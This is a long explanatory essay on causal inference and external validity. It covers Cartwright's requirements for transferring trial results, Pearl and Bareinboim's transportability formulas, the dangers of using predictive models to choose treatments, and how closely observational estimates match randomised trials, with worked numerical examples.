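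These are good reasons to distrust small trials, but weaker reasons to distrust a large trial in which no rare factor has a huge effect. An average effect has limited meaning whatever the size of the trial. Deaton (2019), in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, points out that a positive average effect implies only that at least one person benefited. If one person in a hundred gains 200 points and the rest lose one point each, the average gain is just over one point.

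### Four requirements

To get from "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us", Cartwright says we need four things:

- **Shared laws:** the causal principle that operated in the study must also hold in the new place. She found three toasters on sale in Oxford and doubted that they had the same structure inside, and societies may differ more than toasters do.
- **Support factors:** whatever the policy needs in order to work must be present.
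- **Ladders:** the concrete thing we do must amount to the same thing, described more abstractly, in both places.
- **Unbroken bridges:** every step from the policy to the outcome must work.

The third requirement is the least familiar. An object moving under its own inertia follows a straight line on a flat surface and a great circle, like the equator, on a sphere. Both are the shortest path between two points, so the abstract law that the object follows the shortest path holds on both surfaces, while the law about great circles holds only on the sphere.

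The planners expected that teaching mothers and supplying food would improve children's nutrition. Cartwright explains that this failed in Bangladesh because many families gave the child the programme's food in place of the usual meal, which someone else ate. In India, children ate the programme's food in addition to their usual meals.

Mothers often didn't control what their children ate, either. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and when a woman lived with her mother-in-law, the mother-in-law ran the household. According to the evaluator Howard White, women living with their mothers-in-law in more conservative areas were less likely to take part in the programme. Cartwright suggests that a more abstract principle holds in both countries: nutritional knowledge helps a child when the person who has it gives the child extra food, controls the buying and sharing of food, and puts the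 child's interests first.

This is plausible, but people worked it out after the programme had failed. Mothers-in-law can't be the whole explanation, since only a sizeable minority of women lived with them. Weinberger (2014) raises a further problem in *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of a book by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie. The book's advice is to educate the person with power over the family's food. Someone who knew only the Indian results could equally have concluded that programmes should educate whoever supervises the child. Both rules fit Tamil Nadu, but they could lead to different programmes in Bangladesh.

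Weinberger also shows that the line between a missing law and a missing support factor depends on how we write the equation. We could say that a mother's education has no place in Bangladesh's equation for child health. Or we could use one equation for both countries:

health ← a + b₁ × (mother's education) + b₂ × (mother-in-law's education) + W

The law is now the same in both places, and only the support factors behind b₁ and b₂ differ. Both descriptions give the same prediction, but the first would lead an evaluator to look for a different cause, and the second to look for whatever was keeping b₁ low.

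The fourth requirement can fail even when each general principle is true. Cartwright imagines social workers pressing fathers to attend parenting classes, which should help by teaching them how to care for their children. In some communities, though, having to attend is a public humiliation that might make a father violent. Social workers could not learn of this risk from good results among other fathers.

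### When everyone gets the policy

After a trial in Tennessee found that smaller classes improved reading scores, California reduced its class sizes but didn't get the same benefit. According to Weinberger, Cartwright and Hardie's book attributes this to California's shortage of teachers and classrooms.

The arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. A school with 600 pupils in classes of 30 needs 20 teachers and 20 rooms. For classes of 20, it needs 30 of each. Suppose the ten new teachers are inexperienced and their pupils score 12 points lower as a result, while the smaller classes add 4 points for everyone. A third of the pupils have a new teacher, so the average change is:

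4 − 12/3 = 0

In this example, smaller classes help every pupil exactly as much as the trial found. In Cartwright's equation, b is unchanged, but the policy has lowered W. A trial in a few schools might not reveal this, because a few schools can hire good teachers without using up the supply.

Deaton and Cartwright give an example from farming in which the effect changes sign. A trial finds that a new way of using fertiliser increases cocoa harvests and the incomes of the farmers who use it. But if every cocoa farmer adopts it, the price of cocoa falls. If harvests rose by 20% and the price fell by 30%, for instance, farmers' income from sales would be 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 of what it was. The trial is still useful, because an economist can put its estimate of the extra harvest into a model of the whole market. The model also needs to include how buyers respond, which the trial didn't measure.

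### Capacities

A causal law, as Cartwright understands it, holds for a particular arrangement of other causes and underlying structure. An experiment that removes every interfering factor can show that C causes E when those factors are absent, but not when they are present. Likewise, P(y|do(x)) describes one population, and we can't assume it holds in another without further evidence. The drug in the hospital example lowers survival by 15 percentage points if everyone takes it, because only 25% of patients are resistant. If 80% were resistant, it would raise survival by 18 points.

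Cartwright thinks that capacities do carry over to new settings. A capacity is a stable power to contribute to an effect in a fixed way. A magnet, for example, has the capacity to attract metal objects, so it will pull on a metal earring stuck between floorboards even if the earring doesn't move. Cartwright distinguishes the capacity from its exercise (the pull) and from the result (whether the earring moves). Someone who knows only about the capacity can confidently predict the pull, but can say only that the magnet may well get the earring out.

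When there is a capacity, a measurement in one setting can be useful in a very different one. Galileo could measure the strength of gravity with balls rolling down slopes, and a century later Euler could use the same constant to calculate the paths of cannonballs. But the experiments with rolling balls couldn't show that the constant would be the same for cannonballs, so Euler also needed a well-supported theory.

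Economists sometimes hope for something similar. Two studies measured how working hours respond to a temporary change in pay, one among baseball stadium vendors and the other among bicycle messengers in Zurich. If this response is a stable feature of workers in general, the results could help predict the effects of a tax. Cartwright doesn't know whether it is, and she quotes Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, who thought economics probably had few such constants. The idea of a capacity explains why some findings hold in new settings, but a policymaker can't use it to predict which ones will.

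### Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transport

There is also a mathematical theory of when findings from one population can be transferred to another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) considers the case where researchers have run a trial in one population and can only observe the other. It represents what the two populations have in common using a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra node, S, that has an arrow into each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. If there is no arrow from S to a variable, we are assuming that the same mechanism produces it in both.

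In an example from Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and we want to know its effect in New York, where the mix of ages is different. If nothing else relevant differs, S points only to age, and the answer is:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

where z is age and the stars mark probabilities in New York. The formula takes the results for each age group from Los Angeles and weights them by New York's population. In the tutoring example, where z is whether a child has a quiet place to study, it gives an effect of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 points for the second town. This is Cartwright's average of b, calculated with the new town's support factors.

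*SCM and meta analysis* (2021), an Ohio State University note, also sets out a graphical test of whether this formula applies for a variable Z that the treatment doesn't affect. The test is whether X and Z together block every path from S to Y once the arrows into X are erased.

Without the diagram, we can't tell which variables to reweight by. Suppose a second hospital has never used the drug, and 76% of its patients have the symptom, compared with 23.75% at the first. Its doctors could reweight the first hospital's results for patients with and without the symptom. But the difference has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps 80% of the second hospital's patients are resistant. Or perhaps only 25% are, as in the first hospital, and a salty local diet gives many other patients high blood pressure.

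| | Survive if all take the drug | Survive if none do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate from reweighting by symptom | 76.4% | 60.6% |
| Truth if 80% are resistant | 80% | 62% |
| Truth if the cause is diet | 25% | 40% |

If more patients are resistant, S points to resistance, and holding the symptom fixed doesn't block the path S → resistance → survival. The estimate is slightly wrong because 17% of patients without the symptom are now resistant, compared with 1.64% in the first hospital. If the cause is diet, S points only to the symptom, which is a collider on the path from S to survival. The doctors should then use the first hospital's overall results unchanged. If they reweight instead, they will give everyone a drug that lowers survival by 15 points.

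The second hospital can find out which explanation is wrong by checking the survival rate in its own records. None of its patients have had the drug, so the rate should be 62% under one explanation and 40% under the other.

A difference can also lie between the policy and the outcome, as it did in Bangladesh. Suppose 60% of children who eat extra food reach a healthy weight, compared with 40% of those who don't, and nobody gets extra food without the programme. In the first country, 80% of the children in the programme eat extra food. In the second, only 20% do, because other members of their families eat the rest. If S points only to whether the child eats extra food, and no hidden factor affects both this and the child's weight, the formula is:

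P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|do(x))

Under the programme, the share of healthy children is 56% in the first country (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%) and 44% in the second (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40%). The programme's benefit falls from 16 percentage points to 4. Predicting this before a national launch would require finding out how many children in the second country would eat more, perhaps with a small pilot.

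Sometimes no formula exists. If S points to the outcome, the outcome may have a completely different equation in the new population, so the trial is no help. We would have to rely on the new population's own records, which may not be enough if a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome.

Researchers can use the diagram to check whether a formula exists before they collect any data. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) notes that the do-calculus is complete for this problem too, so it yields a formula whenever one exists.

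### Has the problem been solved?

Deaton and Cartwright accept that this theory is more general than simple reweighting, but they say it "takes us back to the situation that RCTs are designed to avoid", because it requires a complete and correct account of the causal structure. A trial lets researchers do without such an account, but they lose this advantage when they apply the result elsewhere.

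In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Pearl (2018) welcomed Deaton and Cartwright's attack on the special status of trials. But he was puzzled that they called for combining many kinds of evidence without using the theory he and Bareinboim had developed for that purpose, and he suspected that they didn't know it well. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016) had reviewed the theory in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*.

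Pearl replied that the new assumptions are easier to defend than those a trial avoids. Researchers may have no idea why patients choose a treatment, but they know a good deal about how they recruited people for a trial, since they partly control recruitment. He also argued that completeness shows exactly which assumptions we need. Critics therefore can't reject the theory for assuming too much, since any other method would need the same assumptions or others in their place. In his view, this makes the problem of generalising "solved".

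Pearl is right that transporting a result doesn't always leave us with the problem we started with. In the tutoring example, a researcher needs to know about quiet places to study and whether the towns differ in anything else that changes the effect of tutoring. She doesn't need to know every cause of test scores, or why some parents hire tutors.

In their reply, Deaton and Cartwright said they were happy to recommend Pearl and Bareinboim's work, with some caveats. The theory leaves out cases in which causes act on each other simultaneously, such as supply, demand and price. It also requires knowing what two populations have in common, as well as how they differ, because every missing arrow from S is a claim that a mechanism is the same in both. They are also concerned with what justifies such claims, which the theorems don't address.

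The last point limits what Pearl can mean by "solved". He and Bareinboim have solved the problem of what follows from a given selection diagram. If a planner in Bangladesh had left out the arrow to whether children eat the extra food, the diagram would have produced a precise formula that gave the wrong answer.

### Recent work

Several recent papers relax the theory's assumptions or list them more fully. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) lists some that are easy to overlook: people in the two populations must not affect each other, researchers must measure outcomes in the same way, and the treatment must be the same in both places. The last assumption failed in Bangladesh, where the programme's food often replaced a child's usual meal.

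*Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) extends selection diagrams to people who affect each other, as the cocoa farmers do through the price. It allows the populations to differ both in people's characteristics and in the network that connects them.

Other methods give a range instead of an exact answer. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use data from other settings to calculate upper and lower limits on how well each action would do in a new one. If we know only that between 10% and 40% of a town's children have a quiet place to study, tutoring will add between 1 and 4 points on average. A town that already has a policy worth at least 5 points doesn't need to try tutoring. Park and Lee's method discards such actions and chooses among the rest by trial and error. Its guarantee depends on the limits being correct, and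 they tested it only on invented models whose equations they knew. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) takes a similar approach, and *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) applies selection diagrams to learning from records of past decisions.

The standard theory also assumes that both populations have the same variables and the same causal graph, and that we know which mechanisms differ. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* aims to relax this by relating models at different levels of detail. The original theory handles this part of Cartwright's problem least well. A selection diagram can represent shared laws, support factors and the steps between a policy and its outcome, but only after someone has chosen the variables. If a diagram has a variable for "mother's knowledge" but none for who controls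 the food, it can't represent the influence of mothers-in-law who do.

In Bangladesh, the information was available. White learned about the influence of mothers-in-law by reading anthropologists' work on the country.

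## Predictors as guides to action

Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transport starts from a completed trial, but many hospitals and public agencies have only their records and a predictor trained on them. Such a predictor estimates what happens to people under the practices in force when the records were made. If a decision changes those practices, the estimates may no longer apply.

### Two predictors for one hospital

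The hospital could train two predictors on its records. The first uses only whether the patient took the drug, and predicts 74% survival with it and 32% without it. Treating everyone would lower survival from 44.2% under current practice to 25%, even though these predictions seem to favour it.

The second predictor also uses the symptom:

| | Predicted survival with the drug | Predicted survival without it |
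| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom | 100% | 70% |
| No symptom | 1.64% | 30.66% |

Choosing the better option in each row means treating only the patients with the symptom. Survival is then:

0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.2375 + 0.2338 = 47.1%

This is nearly as good as the 47.5% that doctors could achieve if they knew who was resistant.

Both predictors correctly estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. The second leads to a better decision because the symptom is the right variable to use in the adjustment formula, and we know this only because we know how the doctors choose whom to treat.

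The second predictor is also more accurate, but we can't rely on accuracy to pick the inputs. Adding tar in the lungs to a predictor that already uses smoking would improve its forecasts of cancer but hide the effect of smoking.

### The need for overlap

The second predictor needs both treated and untreated patients in each row. This is the positivity assumption, often called overlap in machine learning, and it holds here only because the doctors don't always follow their usual practice. Suppose they had treated everyone with the symptom and nobody else. All the treated patients in the records would have survived, along with 30.66% of the untreated, but there would be no records of untreated patients with the symptom or treated patients without it.

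A predictor would still produce numbers for those groups. One predictor's predictions of survival might depend only on the drug and another's only on the symptom, and both would fit the records perfectly. If the hospital relied on the first, it would treat everyone, and survival would fall from 47.1% to 25%. The second would predict no effect from the drug, and if the hospital stopped using it, survival would fall to 40%.

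Overlap gets harder to achieve as we add inputs, because there are fewer people who match on all of them but had different treatments.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions don't require an estimate of an effect. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) explain that someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know how likely rain is, while someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

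They express the difference in a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

The first term is the direct value of the action. For an umbrella, this depends on how much it rains, so we need a forecast of Y. The second term is the value of any change the action makes to Y, so we need a causal effect. This term is zero for an umbrella because an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. A rain dance has no direct value, so its first term is zero and only the causal effect matters.

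Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They studied 98,090 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, who had the operation in 2010. They used earlier insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the 10% with the highest predicted risk.

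They estimated that giving those operations to eligible people at lower risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

The proposal still rests on causal assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them, and treated later deaths as unaffected by it. They also had to consider whether the patients at highest risk of dying might benefit most from a new joint. They found that these patients had about as many injections and doctor's visits for joint pain as others, which suggests a similar need. So a forecast may be all we need to make a decision, but we need causal knowledge to know that.

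Bail is another example. A judge needs to predict what a defendant would do if released, and already knows that a defendant in jail can't commit crimes outside. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a predictor for this purpose and estimated that using it could reduce every category of crime. But court records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. If judges jail people partly because of something that isn't in the file, such as threats made in court, the people they release will be safer than the people they jail with the same file. A predictor trained on the people released would then underestimate the danger of releasing the others.

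### High risk and high benefit

Agencies often use predictors to find the people at highest risk and help them first. A person's risk is the chance of a bad outcome without help, while the benefit is the difference that help would make. For people with features x, the average benefit is:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

In the hospital, 30% of patients with the symptom would die without the drug, compared with 69% of the others. If doctors gave the drug only to the high-risk group, survival would be:

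0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 17.9%

That is worse than treating everyone or no one.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares the two approaches using data from five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the benefit varied a lot among people at similar risk.

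Targeting by benefit did much better when Sharma and Wilder gave their model part of the outcomes in advance, so that it could estimate benefits accurately. This was true even for a policymaker who gave extra weight to helping the worst off. But the features recorded in most of the trials weren't enough to estimate individual benefits accurately, so an agency with similar data might do no better by trying to target benefit than by targeting risk.

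### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, but a simpler system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

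The pattern was real because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients overall. Suppose that 11% of all patients die under current practice, and that 5% of patients with asthma die in intensive care but 25% would die at home. A predictor would correctly learn the 5% figure, but a hospital that used the predictor to decide whom to send home would raise these patients' risk to 25%.

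The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived because of extra care. The researchers chose logistic regression, a less accurate model, because they could read the weight it gave each feature and correct the one for asthma.

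Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 patients to train a more accurate model that people could also read. It learned the same pattern for asthma and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get.

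The repair is also limited. An expert can delete the asthma term or make it positive, but the records can't show how large it should be if hardly any patients with asthma went without intensive care. Deleting the term may not remove the pattern, since wheezing was also an input to the model and could partly stand in for asthma. Experts noticed the asthma rule because it was surprising, and they might accept a misleading pattern that matched their expectations.

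### Accurate predictors that do harm

Once doctors use a predictor to choose treatments, it affects the outcomes it was meant to predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre decides to give it only to those with the best predicted chance of living six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse chances, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though it works better on their tumours.

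Here are some invented figures for 200 patients:

| | Patients | Survive if everyone is treated | Survive under the new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing tumours | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 100 | 40 | 20 |

The policy costs 20 lives, yet the predictor now looks better. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Before the change, 60% of the survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60% of those who died had fast-growing ones. Afterwards the figures are 75% and 67%:

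Before: 0.6 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.60
After: 0.75 × 0.67 + ½ × (0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.67) = 0.71

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a predictor with one yes-or-no input, in a setting where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that if the treatment harms neither group and now goes only to the group with the better predicted outcome, the AUC will stay the same or rise. This change is good for patients if nobody was treated before, but it harms the excluded group if everyone was treated and that group benefited. The AUC can also fall because a treatment works. If doctors give an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

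Another measure is calibration, which means that among people to whom a predictor gives a 40% chance, for example, 40% have the outcome. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a predictor can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if using it changed nobody's chances. Each group's prediction is the same before and after, so if it is correct both times, the share of the group with the outcome must also be the same.

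In the cancer example, checking calibration would reveal the harm, because only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive instead of the predicted 40%. In practice, other changes may also have affected survival. With more inputs, patients who benefit and patients who are harmed can also have the same predicted chance of survival, so the changes in their survival could cancel out. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which some doctors, chosen at random, have access to the predictor and others don't. Comparing outcomes between the two groups' patients shows whether the predictor helps.

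Retraining the predictor on new records can make such a mistake permanent. The new cancer predictor would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance instead of 40%, which seems to justify withholding radiotherapy. Nobody in that group would be getting it, so the new records could not show that it works. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a predictor leads doctors to deny ECMO to people who have had stem-cell transplants, no one will notice if better machines could now save them.

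### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if making it affects the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because people would react to any forecast that carried authority.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose an app forecasts how full a road will be, and drivers avoid the road if the forecast is high:

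y = 0.8 − 0.6ŷ

where ŷ is the forecast and y is the result, both as shares of the road's capacity. If the app forecasts 20%, drivers flock to the road and it is 68% full. If it forecasts 50%, the road is 50% full. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that some forecast will always come true as long as the result depends continuously on the forecast.

The app could find this forecast by repeatedly using the last result as its next forecast. Starting from 20%, it would forecast 68%, then 39%, then 56%, getting closer to 50% each time. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, with 1.2 in place of 0.6, each error would be larger than the last. Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeatedly retraining a predictor converges in this way if changes in the predictor don't change the data too much and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

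Their theory distinguishes two goals. Let θ stand for a predictor's settings, D(θ) for the data that result from using it, and Risk for its average error:

- **Stability:** θₛ is stable if no other θ has a smaller Risk(θ, D(θₛ)). Retraining on the data it produces would not change it.
- **Optimality:** θₒ is optimal if no other θ has a smaller Risk(θ, D(θ)). Each predictor is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

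Neither goal depends on whether the outcomes are good for anyone. Suppose the cancer centre gives radiotherapy to patients with a predicted chance of survival above 50%. The retrained predictor, which predicts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 20% for the others, is stable. It is also optimal if we measure error by the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Its error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the original predictor when everyone was treated, because withholding treatment made the deaths easier to predict.

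We can reduce a predictor's error by fitting the data as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by using predictions to change the data, which they call steering. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that we can always predict social events accurately, however people react to the predictions, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

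### When a biased estimate is good enough

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that people worry too much about bias. A business deciding whether to send a customer an offer only needs to know whether the increase in sales would be worth the cost, not exactly how large the increase would be.

Suppose a business could make an offer that costs £1 and would bring in £3. A small experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the £3, but with a standard deviation of £4, so there is a 31% chance that the estimate falls below £1 and the business wrongly decides not to make the offer. A huge set of confounded records gives estimates that average £2, with a standard deviation of only 50p, so the chance of the wrong decision is about 2%. But if the bias were larger and the estimates averaged 50p, the business would decide wrongly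 84% of the time, and more records would increase that percentage.

A business that can afford only a fixed number of offers just needs to rank its customers by how strongly they would respond to one. Overestimating every customer's response by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

Fernández-Loría and Provost go further and suggest that a model of outcomes alone can be enough. They used data on about 14 million people from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown an advertisement to a random 85% of them. One model estimated how much the advertisement increased each person's chance of becoming a customer. The other used only data on people who hadn't seen the advertisement and predicted who would become a customer without it. Targeting based on the second model worked at least as well as targeting based on the first at every level of spending.

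A likely reason is that people already inclined to buy also responded more to the advertisement, and that their inclination was easier to estimate than their response. The same method could do serious harm in another setting. At the hospital, treating the patients with the best chances of surviving without the drug gives the best result that the records allow, and treating those with the worst chances gives the lowest survival of any policy we have considered. At the cancer centre, treating those with the best chances did the harm. Doctors therefore can't tell from predicted survival which group will benefit.

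Bias is also more dangerous when it can reverse the sign of an effect, as it does for the hospital's first predictor. Fernández-Loría and Provost get some support from Sharma and Wilder, who deliberately biased the data and found that targeting by benefit usually still beat targeting by risk. But this held only where benefits could be estimated well without the bias.

No one can tell from confounded records alone whether the bias is small enough to ignore. Fernández-Loría and Provost point out that testing a way of choosing whom to treat usually takes much less data than training a model of individual effects. A business can therefore train a model on whatever records it has, then run a modest experiment to see whether using the model improves results. This is sensible where experiments are possible and mistakes do little harm.

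### Rules and guidance

Liu, Raji, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) that introducing an automated prediction system amounts to a change of policy, because it changes how decision-makers act. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes that organisations assess how strongly a predictor is likely to change its surroundings and how serious those changes would be.

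In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that supports medical decisions from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. One condition is that health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA thinks professionals may be unable to do this when a decision is urgent. In an example quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, software that predicts the risk of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours still counts as a device.

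A doctor who reviewed the pneumonia model would probably question the idea that asthma protects people. The same review might not catch the cancer centre's mistake, because patients with fast-growing tumours do have worse chances. To catch it, the doctor would have to ask how patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy.

If software counts as a medical device, regulators also expect companies to monitor it after it goes into use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed the FDA's principles for machine learning and a paper by the European Medicines Agency, and found that the monitoring these documents describe focuses mostly on how accurate the predictions are. They suggest that regulators may sometimes need to require companies to track changes in treatment and patient outcomes as well.

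## How closely non-experimental estimates match experiments

Researchers can't tell from observational data alone whether an adjustment has removed all the confounding. But if there has also been a randomised trial, they can set aside its control group, estimate the effect using observational data instead, and compare the result with the trial's own estimate.

### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde made the best-known comparison of this kind in 1986. He used data from the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and school dropouts. The organisers had randomly assigned about half of the people they studied to a control group. Compared with that group, training raised yearly earnings by $886 for men and $851 for women.

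LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and adjusted for the differences with the standard methods of the time. Many of the resulting estimates were large and negative, which would mean that training had made people poorer. In 1975, before the training began, men in the programme had earned an average of $3,000, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. The estimates also varied widely between methods, and checking how well each model fitted the data did little to help choose between them.

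In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came to a more hopeful conclusion. They compared 185 of the trained men, whose 1974 earnings were also on record, only with survey men who had similar propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person with given recorded features gets the treatment. Their estimates were close to the trial's figure for this group, $1,794.

*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) repeated the exercise with modern methods, including machine learning. Before any adjustment, the trained men earned $8,497 less than the men in the larger survey, so the raw comparison was wrong by more than $10,000. After adjustment for ten recorded features, every method gave a positive estimate, and several came close to the trial's $1,794. Imbens and Xu also used the other survey, dropping men who had no counterpart in the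 other group, and there every estimate was negative. The trial's estimate for the remaining men was $306, a difference that could be due to chance. In LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the modern estimates were also negative.

Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which estimates a treatment's effect on something it can't have affected. They used 1975 earnings, so the true effect was zero. Every method found a large loss, even when it adjusted for 1974 earnings. The main estimates also adjust for 1975 earnings, so the failed test doesn't prove them wrong. But without the trial, nobody would have had good reason to believe them, and Imbens and Xu think the match with $1,794 may have given researchers false confidence.

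The estimates for different kinds of men were wrong even where the average was right. The effects estimated with the trial's control group ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. Those estimated with the larger survey ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, and more than a quarter of the men appeared to lose from training. An agency that used the survey estimates to decide whom to train would have turned those men away.

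### Advertising on Facebook

LaLonde had few variables and small samples. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 advertising experiments with a median of 7.3 million users each, and over 5,000 features for each user. In every experiment, Facebook withheld an advertisement from a random control group. Gordon and colleagues ignored that group and compared users who saw the advertisement with users who were eligible to see it but didn't.

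They adjusted for the differences in two ways. One was matching on propensity scores. The other, double machine learning, combines a model of who sees the advertisement with a model of who responds. The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage by which an advertisement increased each outcome:

| | Experiment | Matching | Double machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
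| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Errors of this size can change a decision. If a campaign must raise sales by 10% to pay for itself, an advertiser who believes the 24% estimate will run it and lose money.

The bias comes from how Facebook chooses who sees each advertisement. An advertisement appears only if it wins an automated auction, which takes into account the advertiser's bid and how likely the user is to respond, so the people who see it are often those who were more likely to buy anyway. As with the hospital's doctors, the remedy would be to adjust for whatever decides who gets the treatment, in this case the inputs to each auction. Platforms typically don't keep those inputs because there are so many auctions.

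Gordon and colleagues therefore call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". They cite a 2021 paper by Tunuguntla that did recover an experiment's result, using detailed records of every bid. Tunuguntla had to build a bidding system to get those records.

### Copying drug trials

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the team specified who could take part, which treatments to compare and which outcome to count, then looked for eligible patients in the claims. It matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered its plan before looking at the results.

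The correlation between the trials' estimates and the project's was 0.82, and 66% of the project's estimates fell within the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. These figures were 0.93 and 88% in the 16 cases where the team could copy the trial closely, and 0.53 and 50% in the other 16.

The following examples come from three of the trials. The numbers are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an outcome occurs in two groups. A ratio below 1 favours the drug under test.

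| | Trial | Claims before matching | Claims after matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Matching removed most of the bias in LEADER but only about half in SAVOR-TIMI. SAVOR-TIMI compared a drug with a placebo, which doctors don't prescribe in ordinary care, so the non-experimental study replaced the placebo group with patients starting a different drug that should have had no effect on the outcome. That drug was much cheaper, so the two groups probably differed in wealth, which insurance claims record poorly.

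Patients in IMPACT had to stop their regular medicine when the trial began, and stopping can make the disease flare up for a while. The trial's result may therefore partly reflect the effect of stopping, which the claims data couldn't show.

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, looked for such differences across 29 of the pairs and found that three accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance: treatment that began in hospital, where claims don't record it; having to stop a regular medicine; and drugs that act slowly, which patients in ordinary care often stop taking too soon. But they chose this set from 1,024 combinations of explanations, so with only 29 pairs, some of the fit could be luck.

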